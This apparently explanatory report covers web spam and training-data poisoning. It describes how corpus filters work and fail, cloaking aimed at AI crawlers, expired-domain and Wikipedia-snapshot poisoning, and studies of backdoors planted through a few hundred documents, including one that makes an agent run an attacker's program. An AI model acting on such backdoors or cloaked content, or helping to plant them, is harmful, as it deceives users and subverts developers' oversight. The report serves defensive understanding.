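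The rules of thumb, from length limits to sentence rules, resemble the features of the 2006 detector, but corpus builders choose them for a different purpose. Ntoulas and colleagues kept features that separated pages people had judged to be spam from those they had judged legitimate. Penedo and colleagues compared a better and a worse version of one crawl on more than 50 statistics, derived 16 candidate rules from the differences, and trained small language models on text filtered by each rule. They kept the three rules that most improved the models' scores on benchmark tests. One of these discards documents in which no more than 12 percent of lines end in punctuation. A rule chosen this way removes spam only if the spam also lowers benchmark scores. The rule most similar to the old tests for keyword stuffing is in *Olmo 3*, which excludes PDF files if spam and search-optimisation keywords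 make up more than 0.4 percent of the words.

Deduplication starts with exact copies, which made up 67 percent of the documents that had passed the rules. To find near-copies, the developers used MinHash, a method that Andrei Broder published in 1997. Each document becomes a set of overlapping sequences of five tokens, which are words or parts of words. The similarity J of two documents is the number of sequences they share divided by the number that occur in either. Nobody can compare every pair among billions of documents, so MinHash gives each document a list of numbers, constructed so that two documents agree on any one number with probability J. Olmo 3's software divides the list into 26 groups of 11 and compares two documents further only if they agree on a whole group. The probability of this is

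P = 1 − (1 − J¹¹)²⁶

At a similarity of 0.8, P is about 90 percent, and at 0.5 it is about 1 percent. The method therefore finds lightly edited copies but misses the same message in new words. If a language model wrote a thousand versions of one disguised advertisement, each worded differently, the method would keep them all.

Search researchers found that the largest clusters of duplicates were spam, but in training data, duplicated text can be better than text without duplicates. When Penedo and colleagues removed duplicates across all of FineWeb's crawls at once, they lost up to 90 percent of the text in the oldest crawls. In a crawl from 2013, the remaining text had more advertisements and incoherent keyword lists than the text they had removed. Good pages probably stay online and reappear in later crawls, while much spam vanishes before it can be crawled again. Removing duplicates within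 each crawl separately produced better models.

The last step is a quality classifier. According to *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026), the good examples used to train DCLM's classifier are synthetic instructions and answers written for training chatbots, together with highly rated answers from a Reddit forum where people explain things simply. The bad examples are random web pages. Olmo 3's developers added real and synthetic chatbot conversations to the good examples, sorted the documents in each of 24 topics into 20 levels of quality, and drew more heavily on the higher levels. Unlike earlier web search classifiers, which were trained on pages that people had labelled as deceptive or honest, these classifiers are trained to recognize text that resembles a helpful answer.

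No step in this sequence judges a site as a whole, as Panda did. Apart from the blocklist and deduplication, each step assesses one document at a time, so ten thousand thin articles from one content farm are treated as unrelated documents. Enforcing a rule against scaled content abuse would require information about how many pages a site produced and for what purpose.

### Why fluent falsehood passes

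None of these steps checks whether a document is true. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured the consequences using text from Poison Fountain, a service run by an opponent of AI. The service supplies websites with text and computer code that contain deliberate errors, for them to give to AI crawlers. The researchers collected 2,000 of its responses in August 2026. Three people checked a sample of 322 and found fabricated facts, broken logic or other defects in 68 percent.

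Filtering made almost no difference for code. A public pipeline for selecting code accepted 93.6 percent of Poison Fountain's output and 95.0 percent of unfiltered code from GitHub. In the audited sample, 66.5 percent of the code was defective before filtering and 65.2 percent afterwards.

The results for text varied by pipeline. C4, in the table below, is an older corpus whose simple rules many later projects borrowed.

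| Share of documents that survive | FineWeb | C4 | DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain text | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Genuine technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |
| Unfiltered Common Crawl pages | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |
| Text already in FineWeb | 84.8% | 79.6% | 1.2% |

DCLM's pipeline passed only 0.1 percent of the false text, but it also rejected nearly all of the genuine text in the other rows. FineWeb's filters removed most of the false text, mainly through a rule that most words must contain a letter, which technical writing often breaks. The false text was far more likely to pass than the genuine documentation it resembled.

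The quality classifiers did no better. DCLM's classifier, used alone, rated 42.6 percent of the Poison Fountain text as good enough to keep, compared with 11.2 percent of real English pages from the unfiltered crawl. A classifier trained on chatbot answers may well favour text written by a language model. Zhang and colleagues also tested material from three published poisoning attacks, which survived at rates within 6.4 percentage points of those for clean versions. Fluency tests are similarly weak against posts that people plant on trusted sites.

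Some developers now try to assess truth directly. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* describes language models that score every document on several qualities, including factual accuracy. This may not work well on text written to mislead. Zhang and colleagues gave six language models the same instructions as their human checkers and measured agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The human checkers' agreement with one another was 0.92, while the models' agreement with them ranged from 0.16 to 0.57. Cost is another obstacle. Olmo 3's developers spent about $11,300 on computing for the whole rule-based stage, or less than five cents per million documents, which is too little to pay for checking facts.

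### What reaches the corpus

Zhang and colleagues found 564 distinct documents of deliberately false text, from three sources, in Common Crawl's crawls of January to June 2026. Only one source, a "tarpit" that traps crawlers in an endless maze of generated pages, had been active early enough to appear in FineWeb. The researchers searched 443 million FineWeb documents from two crawls that had captured 36 of the tarpit's pages, and found one of those pages. Its text was nonsense, with the Red Sox playing "against the Dutch", but FineWeb's language filter had rated it as English with 98.5 percent confidence. One page in 36 is close to the 3 percent survival rate that the researchers had measured for the tarpit's archived pages. A single page is a very small amount of text, and the researchers did not train a model to see whether such text has any effect.

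Text planted on someone else's page can benefit from the quality of the text around it. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) simulated replacing the reader comments on archived pages with false material, then ran the pages through the filters used for Olmo 3. The rules of thumb passed 28.8 percent of the pages, the English filter passed 40.4 percent of those, and the quality classifier passed 47.1 percent of the remainder, so 5.5 percent survived all three. With the original comments, 7.2 percent survived. The filters score whole pages, so survival depended mostly on what the site's owner had written.

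Machine-written text is far more common than deliberate poison. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that about 24 percent of pages in the August 2026 crawl contained text that AI had written or edited. The estimate is based on a sample of 5.1 million pages from 71 crawls and corrects for the known errors of AI-text detectors. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. Google's 2024 rule did not stop the growth in supply, although the study did not examine how these pages rank. Not all of this text is spam, since the figure includes pages by honest authors who used AI to improve their prose.

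The distribution of AI-written text across domains resembles that of older spam. Ntoulas and colleagues found no spam on .edu domains in the 2004 crawl, and Spirin and Han give that study's figure for .com as 20 percent. Visokay and colleagues put AI-written or AI-edited text at 6.1 percent of .edu pages and 29.5 percent of .com pages. The share is 11.6 percent on the domains with the highest PageRank and 27.5 percent on those with the lowest. The two lowest PageRank tiers account for about four-fifths of the increase. Sampling more heavily from well-linked sites would therefore also reduce the share of AI-written text.

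All these percentages describe the crawl before filtering. The share in a finished corpus could be lower, because filters remove many thin pages, or higher, if quality classifiers favour the style of chatbots. Most of Olmo 3's 104 crawls predate the widespread use of chatbots, which gives it partial protection that developers relying on 2026 crawls do not have.

### Legitimate text that the filters remove

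Corpus builders have accepted much blunter filters than search engines because wrongly excluding a page causes them fewer problems. A site owner whom a search engine wrongly demotes loses visitors, notices, and can complain. Owners rarely learn that their pages were left out of a corpus, so they don't complain, and developers have so much text that they can discard good pages without lowering their benchmark scores. C4's rule that drops every line without final punctuation removes about 30 percent of the text alone, which is why Penedo and colleagues replaced it with a milder one. *CuraWeb* (2026) warns that uniform thresholds also discard valuable mathematics and science. A stricter filter aimed at poisoned documents would remove still more good text, since there may be only a few hundred of them among billions.

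Filters can remove more text in some dialects than in others. C4 also drops any page that contains a word from a list of offensive terms. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) estimated that this list removed 42 percent of documents in African American English and 32 percent in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2 percent in White-aligned English. Quality classifiers may have a similar effect. Training on FineWeb-Edu, a subset of FineWeb that a classifier selected for educational value, raised a small model's score on a test of science questions from 46 to 57 percent. But models trained on it predicted a collection of African American English tweets less well than models trained on all of FineWeb. This evidence is indirect because it measures how the models performed, not which pages the classifier removed.

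Filtering rules that suit English text can remove pages in other languages before any language filter runs. Olmo 3's English filter removed only 2.4 percent of the original documents, although well under half of Common Crawl is in English, so the earlier rules must already have removed most pages in other languages. That did no harm to a model meant for English, but a developer who reuses the rules for another language may lose much of the material without noticing.

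Quality classifiers also have to be rebuilt for each language, and high accuracy can hide a failure. If nine pages in ten are poor, a classifier that rejects every page is 90 percent accurate. *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (2025) reports on three classifiers that the developers of an Arabic model trained and compared with human judgements. On one set of pages, two of them had high accuracy but identified none of the good pages.

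## Cloaking, expired domains and pages that change after they are checked

Text filters check the copy of a page that a crawler downloaded. A site's owner can send the crawler one copy and human visitors another, or replace the page after it passes the filter. Spammers have used both methods against search engines, and both also work against training datasets and AI assistants.

### Fetching a page under several identities

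A cloaking site chooses what to send each visitor based on information that arrives with the request. Browsers and crawlers identify themselves in a line of text called the user agent, which for Google's crawler contains "Googlebot". The server also receives the visitor's network address and often the address of the page the visitor came from. *Cloak and Dagger* (Wang, Savage and Voelker, 2011) describes a Google search for a celebrity's Twitter account that returned a page apparently full of her name. People who clicked on it from a Windows computer reached a fake antivirus scam.

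One way to detect cloaking is to fetch a page as a crawler and as an ordinary browser and compare the copies, but one copy of each is not enough, as Wu and Davison explained in *Detecting Semantic Cloaking on the Web* (2006). A college home page may feature a different professor on every visit, so its copies differ even without cloaking. Their method therefore used two copies under each identity to see how much the page changed by itself. To avoid fetching four copies of every page, it fetched the second pair only if the crawler's first copy contained enough words or links that the browser's lacked.

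Some of the remaining differences were harmless or even useful to search engines, such as leaving advertising links out of the crawler's copy. Wu and Davison trained a classifier to identify the deceptive ones. It found 85 percent of them, and 93 percent of the pages it flagged were deceptive.

Wang and colleagues built a system called Dagger to track cloaking over time. From March to August 2011, it collected the top 100 Google, Yahoo and Bing results for trending queries, taken from lists of popular searches, and for queries about prescription drugs. Dagger fetched each result while posing as a user who had clicked on it, as Googlebot, and as a user who had come directly to the page. It discarded the pages whose copies were nearly identical, which were about 90 percent. It then checked whether the user's copy matched the search result snippet, which shows some of what the real crawler had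 seen, and finally compared the structure of the copies.

| Average share of results that were cloaked | Google | Yahoo | Bing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trending queries, March 1 to May 4 | 1.11% | 0.84% | 0.25% |
| Drug queries, whole period | 9.4% | 7.7% | 4.0% |

The share of cloaked results varied widely between queries. On Google, 61 percent of the results for "viagra 50mg canada" were cloaked, compared with 7 percent for the median drug query. The researchers checked 317 of the Google results that Dagger had flagged and found that 29 were benign pages that showed crawlers and visitors different content.

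Cloaked pages dropped out of the search results faster than other pages. Nearly 40 percent of those for trending queries left Google's top 100 within a day, compared with 20 percent of all results. This is only indirect evidence that Google was detecting them, since their rank may have fallen for other reasons. Over 80 percent of the pages were still cloaking a week later. Wang and colleagues concluded that cloaking would be profitable if 12 hours of search traffic earned more than it cost to get a page ranked.

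More than half of the cloaked pages in one sample checked whether a visitor claiming to be Googlebot had a Google IP address. Dagger did not have one, but it still caught these pages by comparing what it received when posing as a user with what it received when posing as Googlebot. Spammers earn nothing unless real users see the scam, so Dagger always received the scam when it posed as a user. The site was unlikely to send the same page to the fake Googlebot.

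Cloaking software was later sold on underground forums. *Cloak of Visibility* (Invernizzi, Thomas and colleagues, 2016) examined ten packages obtained there, priced from $167 to $13,188. Sellers also offered a list of 54,166 addresses used by search engines' crawlers, updated twice a day, for $350 a year. To detect cloaking, the researchers, most of whom worked at Google, fetched pages under 11 identities, including mobile phones, home connections and Google's own network. Their classifier was 95.5 percent accurate on labelled pages, with a false positive rate of 0.9 percent. It found cloaking in 11.7 percent of Google's top 100 results for high-risk searches such as luxury goods and weight-loss supplements. This does not show that cloaking had grown since 2011, because the two studies used different queries.

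### Buying a site's reputation

Owners lease domain names, and when an owner stops paying, anyone can register the name. Other sites' links to the old pages stay in place, so the buyer inherits the PageRank or trust from those links until a search engine detects the change. Google calls this expired domain abuse when the buyer's main purpose is to manipulate rankings with content of little value. One of its examples is casino material on a former elementary school site.

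An expired domain can also undermine a seed set, because the reviewer approved a domain name that someone else may later buy. In Common Crawl, a bought domain probably keeps the crawl allowance it got from its old links, while a newly registered one starts with the lowest allowance.

Cloaking and expired domain abuse both exploit the fact that a search engine checks a page once and relies on the result for later visitors, who may get a different page. A site that uses cloaking sends one page to the search engine's crawler and another to ordinary visitors. When a domain expires, a new owner can buy it and replace the pages that the search engine checked.

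### Image datasets with changing contents

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, found the same weakness in the way researchers share training images. A dataset such as LAION-400M is a list of about 400 million web addresses, each with a caption. Its makers do not distribute the images because of cost, privacy and copyright, so every user downloads them from the original sites, perhaps years after the makers collected the list. Someone who buys an expired domain on the list can put new images at the old addresses, while the captions stay the same. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning.

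They looked up every domain in ten datasets in 2022 and worked out how many images a buyer could control.

| Dataset | Released | Images | On expired domains | Buyable for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2.3 billion | 0.29% | at least 0.01% |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 million | 1.51% | at least 0.10% |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 million | 0.71% | at least 0.05% |
| Conceptual 12M | 2021 | 12 million | 1.19% | at least 0.12% |
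| FaceScrub | 2014 | 100,000 | 4.51% | at least 0.61% |
| PubFig | 2010 | 60,000 | 6.48% | at least 0.32% |

Controlling 0.01 percent of the images in either LAION-400M (about 41,000 images) or COYO-700M cost no more than $60 a year. Older datasets tend to be more exposed because more of their domains have lapsed, but new ones can be exposed too. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and on the day of its release 0.1 percent of its images were already on expired domains that together cost less than $1,000.

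An attack also depends on people still downloading the lists. The researchers bought six expired domains from each dataset, returned an error to every image request, and recorded the requests. Over six months they identified more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. To estimate the effect on a model, they replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025 percent of the dataset, in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained an image-recognition model on the result. The domains hosting those images were for sale for $1,000 in total. Attempts to make the model mislabel a chosen picture succeeded 60 percent of the time, and attempts to make a safety filter treat a chosen picture as obscene succeeded more than 90 percent of the time.

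The researchers found no sign that anyone had carried out such an attack. In one dataset, they found a single domain that had changed hands and now served different images, but its new owner was showing advertisements. They found no such domain in LAION-400M.

### Edits timed to a snapshot

Common Crawl and Wikipedia distribute the text itself, so a domain's new owner cannot alter an old snapshot. But a snapshot also preserves anything false that was on a page at the time. Volunteers usually undo vandalism on Wikipedia within minutes, and an AI assistant that reads the live article afterwards gets the corrected text. A snapshot taken before the vandalism is undone keeps it permanently.

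Carlini and colleagues showed that an attacker could time a Wikipedia edit to land shortly before a snapshot captured the article. Wikipedia produced its English snapshots twice a month, on a published schedule and in a regular order, and the researchers could usually estimate to within about half an hour when the process would reach an article. They made no edits themselves, but calculated from 18 months of past edits that about 32 percent of reversals took more than an hour. Combining this figure with their timing predictions, they estimated that an attacker could get false text into the snapshot for 6.5 percent of English articles.

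They call this estimate conservative, but it doesn't account for Wikipedia's limits on rapid editing and its blocks on abusive users, which would make an attack on that scale very unlikely. An attacker could more realistically target a few chosen articles. Of 35 other language editions, 22 were more exposed than the English one, with a median of 8.2 percent and a maximum of 25.3 percent. Developers of multilingual models also tend to rely more on Wikipedia.

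### Hashes, delays and their adoption

For image lists, Carlini and colleagues propose publishing a cryptographic hash of every image, a short code that changes if any part of the file changes. The downloading software recomputes each hash and discards images that do not match. This stops split-view poisoning completely if the hashes date from before the attack, but it also discards many harmless images. Of the 3.3 million images in a 2018 dataset called CC3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. The other 1.8 million had changed, though the change could be as minor as resizing. A looser "perceptual" hash would accept resized images, but attackers can craft a harmful image that passes it.

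"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical" suggests that Wikipedia either take its snapshot in random order or hold it back while trusted editors correct it. If editors need 2.5 hours on average to find vandalism and the snapshot takes 24 hours, random order would keep a malicious edit out of the snapshot for about 90 percent of articles (1 − 2.5/24). Holding the snapshot back for a day would let editors catch about 90 percent of bad edits, compared with 50 percent for a five-minute delay. Neither method helps much with articles that few people watch, or with changes so subtle that editors accept them.

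Adoption has been partial. After the researchers contacted the maintainers, six datasets, including LAION-400M and CC3M, began publishing hashes. The researchers also added a checking option to the program that made about three-quarters of the downloads they had observed, but users have to turn it on. PubFig and FaceScrub already had hashes, but only one of the six most popular download scripts for each checked them. Three datasets released after the paper first appeared had no hashes. Researchers at Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness, but the paper reports no change to the snapshots.

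Hashes cannot protect a general crawl, because nobody has an approved original to compare each page against. Carlini and colleagues suggest trusting only material that appears on many sites, so that an attacker would have to control more of them. This would make an attack harder, just as counting one vote per domain makes link farming harder, but it would also exclude true information that only one site has published.

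### Pages that only AI systems receive

Cloaking aimed at AI systems shows people a harmless copy of a page and gives the AI system the harmful one. This reverses the cloaking used in search spam, which showed the crawler the harmless copy because the target was a person.

The security company SPLX demonstrated this in *OpenAI’s new browser Atlas falls for AI-targeted Cloaking Attack* (2025), using web pages for five fictional job candidates. One candidate's site sent AI systems a more impressive résumé than it sent people. OpenAI's Atlas browser scored her 88 out of 100 and ranked her first. When given the résumés that people saw, the same model scored her 26 and ranked her last, while the other four scores stayed the same. A recruiter who opened her page would not have seen the inflated résumé. SPLX sells AI security products and reported only a demonstration, which shows that the trick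 can work but doesn't measure how often it does. A 2026 test of search spam on AI search products also included cloaked pages.

The best-documented commercial case is *Time* magazine, which began converting its articles into plain text for AI systems in June 2026 and then sold advertisements in those copies. For *How Time Serves Ads to AI Agents*, Lane (2026) requested the same articles under different user-agent names. Requests using the names of OpenAI, Anthropic and Perplexity crawlers returned the plain text, with an advertisement on about a quarter of the pages. The advertisement came before the article and made up 41 to 70 percent of the document. Requests using Googlebot's name returned the page that people see. MarTech's *Time's AI-only ads may be marketing's next frontier* reports that The Register replicated the findings.

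*Time* labels the advertisements as sponsored, so this is not a hidden deception like a drug seller's. However, Lane points out that retrieval systems often split a page into pieces, and a piece from the middle of a long advertisement would carry *Time*'s name without the label. The advertisers are paying for influence over answers. Jonah Goodhart, who runs the company that makes the advertisements, told Digiday that "When you influence ChatGPT, you're influencing potentially all of ChatGPT." But Digiday's *Time has started serving ads to AI agents* gives no evidence that the advertisements have changed any answers, and says it is unclear whether models treat them differently from articles.

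In *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, Chen, Chen and Karray (2026) looked for cloaked pages on 4,705 of the most popular sites in October 2026. From a university network, they requested each page under Chrome's user-agent name and 15 others, then compared the other replies with Chrome's.

| Name given to the site | Sites that refused it | Sites that altered the page |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome again, as a control | 0.2% | 0.9% |
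| Firefox | 0.5% | 1.3% |
| A made-up research bot | 5.7% | 2.9% |
| ChatGPT-User, which fetches pages for ChatGPT's users | 21.2% | 4.6% |
| Googlebot | 21.6% | 5.3% |
| CCBot, Common Crawl's crawler | 25.3% | 3.9% |
| GPTBot, which collects OpenAI's training data | 26.2% | 4.3% |

Most of the altered pages were harmless, such as simpler versions served to any visitor that was not a browser. The researchers reviewed the suspicious passages by hand and found only four sites that addressed AI systems in text missing from the browser's copy. Three were documentation sites with notes for AI readers. The fourth was a major news publisher. The copy it served to AI systems contained a bank's advertisement, which matches the reports about *Time*.

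### Why honest sites make detection harder

Many site owners have good reasons to treat AI crawlers differently. Crawlers use up server capacity, and AI answers may replace the visits that fund the content. Reuters switched from admitting all bots to refusing them by default because it felt it received too little in return, according to Digiday's *Reuters and Time adopt bot-blocking whitelists to rein in AI crawlers*. Owners can state their wishes in a file called robots.txt, but most programs that fetch pages at a user's request ignore it, as Fox (2026) notes in *Complete Reference On Allowing & Blocking LLM Crawlers*. She advises owners who want to stop these programs to block them by name at the server, which uses the same signal as simple cloaking.

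Companies that deliver web pages on behalf of many sites have made it easy to treat bots differently from human visitors. Cloudflare, one of the largest, introduced a maze of decoy pages for misbehaving bots in March 2025, charges for crawling in July 2025, and automatic plain-text copies for AI agents in February 2026. A site that uses any of these will fail a simple comparison of what bots and people receive, whatever its owner's intentions. The decoy pages are a particular problem for a detector because an honest owner is deliberately serving different content.

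Ordinary changes to pages also cause false alarms. When Chen and colleagues compared single copies of pages without allowing for these changes, they flagged 7.2 percent of sites even when the same browser made both visits. They flagged 7.7 to 8.9 percent when the second visitor used an AI crawler's name, so most of the apparent cloaking was noise. Their full method, like Wu and Davison's, measures how much each page changes across repeated browser visits. It kept false alarms below 1 percent and found 97 percent of the alterations the researchers had planted on test pages.

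Outsiders also cannot be sure that a site sends them the same page it sends a real AI crawler. Lane's first test, run with a different program, wrongly suggested that *Time* blocked several crawlers it was serving. Chen and colleagues used Anthropic's real fetching service to request 180 pages that had refused their imitation of it. The real service received 77 percent of them, so many sites were blocking impostors rather than Anthropic.

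Dagger could tolerate this problem because it could always get the scam page by posing as a user. But a site that cloaks against AI can check addresses and send the altered page only to the genuine crawler. Everyone else gets the unaltered page, including an investigator using the crawler's name, so the investigator's copies will match. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their figures for altered pages are lower bounds for this reason.

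AI companies are better placed to make the comparison, since they can fetch a page under their own name and again as an ordinary browser. Chen and colleagues recommend this and suggest flagging text that appears only in the AI system's copy. However, site owners may see the second visit as an attempt to get round their rules. In August 2025, Cloudflare accused Perplexity of using undeclared crawlers to evade sites' instructions not to crawl. A company could reduce the conflict by making the second visit only to pages its declared crawler had already been allowed to fetch.

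Corpus builders have fewer options. An old Common Crawl snapshot contains the copy of each page that the crawler received, and a developer who filters it years later can't find out what a person would have seen that day unless someone else saved the version shown to people.

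## How few documents it takes to poison a model in training

A poisoned page that gets past a corpus builder's filters still has to change the model. Earlier experiments assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the training text, often 0.1 percent. Developers train larger models on more text, so this would mean that poisoning a large model takes far more documents than poisoning a small one. In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK government's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that, for one simple backdoor, the number of poisoned documents needed hardly changed as models grew.

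### 250 documents at every size

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models from scratch in four sizes, measured by the number of parameters (the values that training adjusts). They trained every size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule of thumb for using computing power efficiently, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the text and trained three models for each combination, 72 in all.

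The backdoor made a model write gibberish whenever its input contained a trigger phrase. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. The researchers tested the models by having them continue 300 ordinary passages with and without the trigger, then measured the perplexity of the results. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is. A value of 50 means that each token was, on average, as hard to predict as a choice among 50 equally likely ones. The researchers counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

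The attack failed at every model size with 100 documents and succeeded at every size with 250. After the successful attacks, the models still wrote normally when the trigger was absent. The last column of the table below gives approximate values from Anthropic's charts.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Share of tokens in the 250 documents | Rise in perplexity after the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
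| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 240 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 410–520 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 400–500 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 400–500 |

The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, yet its backdoor was no weaker. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn from fewer examples, which could offset the dilution of the poisoned documents.

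Two further experiments had similar results. In one, the researchers resumed the training of an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the share of poisoned text from 0.1 to 5 percent, and the attack's success still depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had received. In the other, they gave GPT-3.5 Turbo extra training through OpenAI's public service. They needed 50 to 90 poisoned examples to make the same backdoor work more than 80 percent of the time, whether the dataset held 1,000 examples or 100,000.

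The headline number comes from a narrow test. Gibberish is easy to teach and measure, and Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for more harmful behaviour, such as writing insecure code. The researchers also put the documents straight into the training data. On the open web, the documents would first have to pass a corpus builder's filters, which could easily catch pages that end in hundreds of random tokens. The experiments also didn't show any general change in what the models state as true, since a model that produces gibberish after one phrase answers everything else as before.

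Souly and colleagues also stopped before realistic post-training, the later stages that turn a text predictor into a helpful and safe assistant. In a small test, they trained the German-switching model to answer German questions in English, and the backdoor almost disappeared. But a developer who doesn't suspect an attack wouldn't know, as they did, which behaviour to train away.

### A trigger has no competitors

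A spam page has to outrank other pages, but a trigger document has nothing to compete with in the training corpus. It trains the model to continue an invented phrase in a particular way, and because clean pages don't contain that phrase, adding more of them does little to counteract the training. Growth of the web therefore helps this kind of attacker, who gets more places to plant documents without having to plant more of them.

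The attacker still has to get the documents in. Anthropic argues that this access was always the main obstacle, more than the exact number of documents. Graf and colleagues estimated the odds for reader comments. They detected comments on 3.4 percent of crawled pages, 71.9 percent of their simulated comments survived the conversion of pages to plain text, and 5.5 percent of those pages passed the filters:

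0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

At that rate, an attacker who tried pages at random would need about 190,000 attempts to place 250 documents. Automated commenting software could make that many attempts, though the estimate ignores bot protections that aren't visible in a page's code. Attackers can't use advertisements to place the documents, because Common Crawl does not run the scripts that load them.

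Someone also has to include the trigger in the finished model's input. Search spammers target queries that people already type, but nobody types an invented phrase by accident. Anthropic suggests that a site owner might put such a phrase on a page to make models unusable when they retrieve it.

### False claims do have competitors

An attacker who wants a model to give wrong medical advice has a problem closer to the spammer's, because the corpus already contains a great deal of correct advice. Alber, Yang and colleagues simulated such an attack on the Pile, a public collection of training text, in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025). According to TechSpot, they chose 60 topics with more than 14 million references in the Pile and had GPT-3.5 write the false articles.

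Replacing 0.001 percent of the training tokens was enough to make the models more likely to repeat medical errors. TechSpot reports that over 7 percent of answers at that level of poisoning contained wrong information, but that figure is hard to interpret without the error rate of an unpoisoned model. A review, *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, puts the increase in harmful answers at 4.8 percent. The effect looks modest, but it occurred without a trigger in the prompt.

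Alber and colleagues estimated that an attack of the same strength on Llama 2, a model trained on 2 trillion tokens, would take 40,000 articles and cost less than $100 to write. That is 160 times as many documents as Souly and colleagues used. The estimate assumes that the attacker needs a fixed share of the training text, but the 2025 backdoor results contradict that assumption for attacks that use a trigger. Neither team held the number of false articles constant while adding clean data, so it is unknown whether the assumption holds for false claims that compete with correct text.

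The poisoned medical models did as well as clean ones on the standard medical benchmarks. Alber and colleagues therefore checked the answers instead, using a biomedical knowledge graph, a database that records accepted facts as links between concepts, such as a drug and the disease it treats. Their software picks out the medical terms in an answer and compares the stated relations with the graph. It caught 91.9 percent of the harmful content and had an F1 score of 85.7 percent. F1 combines the share of harmful content caught, R, with the share of flags that are correct, P:

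F1 = 2PR/(P + R)

Solving for P gives about 80 percent, so roughly one flag in five was a false alarm. The check works equally well on errors unrelated to poisoning, and NYU Langone, the researchers' institution, says it can run on consumer hardware. However, it requires experts to have already recorded the accepted facts. Medicine has such records, but no comparable database covers which hearing aid is best.

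### What survives later training

Two studies from 2026 used smaller models than the 2025 experiments but continued through post-training with clean data. They reached opposite conclusions about size.

Graf and colleagues planted claims in training data that one company was better than a rival, for example that Citroën was better than Renault. In a model with 1.3 billion parameters, poisoning 0.1 percent of the tokens raised the preference for the favoured company by 19 percentage points. Further training on clean examples of chat and safe behaviour reduced that increase to 2.6 points. The smallest model, with 65 million parameters, kept about 40 percent of the effect after this training, while the two largest kept less than 15 percent.

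In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a more dangerous backdoor, which made the trained agent download and run an attacker's program. They trained models on 100 billion tokens from FineWeb, up to 0.1 percent of them poisoned, and then taught the models to operate a computer by typing commands. They gave each agent 32 attempts at every prompt and counted the attack as successful if any attempt produced the malicious command.

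| Parameters | Trigger that occurs naturally on the target's computer | Rare trigger that the attacker has to plant |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Larger models kept more of this backdoor. Without the trigger, the models produced the command in at most 0.06 percent of attempts. The natural trigger was a type of file path containing a company's name, and paths that never appeared in the poisoned documents worked equally well.

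One plausible reason for the disagreement is that ordinary post-training includes many balanced comparisons, which weaken a general preference, but few or no examples that contain the trigger. Hu and colleagues also found that documents stating the rule as a fact in ordinary prose worked far better than imitation conversations. They suggest that later training overwrites response habits more easily than it corrects what the model has learned as fact.

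Hu and colleagues got their strong results by poisoning 0.1 percent of the training data, or 100 million tokens in about 500,000 documents. When they cut the poison to 2,500 documents, the success rate with the rare trigger fell from 20.0 to 1.4 percent, with a single training run at each amount. Those 2,500 documents contained about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. A small amount of text can thus have an effect that survives post-training, but so far only a weak one. Hu and colleagues trained all their models on the same 100 billion tokens, so they did not test whether the number of poisoned documents needed stays constant as the data grows.

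### The arithmetic of a filter

Suppose a corpus has a billion pages, of which 250 are poisoned, and a filter catches 99 percent of poisoned pages with a false positive rate of 0.1 percent. No published filter is known to do this well against fluent poison. It would flag

250 × 0.99 ≈ 248 poisoned pages

999,999,750 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000,000 clean pages

Only about one flagged page in 4,000 would be poisoned. A reviewer who spent 30 seconds on each flagged page would need more than 8,000 hours, or about four years of full-time work. Spam was much more common in the 2004 web crawl that Ntoulas and colleagues studied. It made up nearly 14 percent of pages, so about nine in ten of their detector's flags were correct, even though its false positive rate was 13 times higher than the one assumed here.

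Running a second filter of the same accuracy on the flagged pages would leave 245 poisoned pages and 1,000 clean ones, which people could check in a day or so. This works only if the two filters make unrelated mistakes, which is probably not true of two classifiers that both judge writing style.

A developer can delete every flagged page without checking any of them, though. This would remove 0.1 percent of the corpus, and Olmo 3's developers discarded about 85 percent of theirs. The two or three poisoned pages left would be far fewer than the 100 that failed to poison a model in the 2025 experiments. False positives therefore matter little, provided they are not mostly in one dialect or on one subject.

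How much poison the filter has to catch depends on how many pages the attacker can plant.

| Share of poison caught | Pages left from 250 | Pages an attacker must plant for 250 to remain |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 100 | 625 |
| 90% | 25 | 2,500 |
| 99% | 2 or 3 | 25,000 |
| 99.9% | 0 or 1 | 250,000 |

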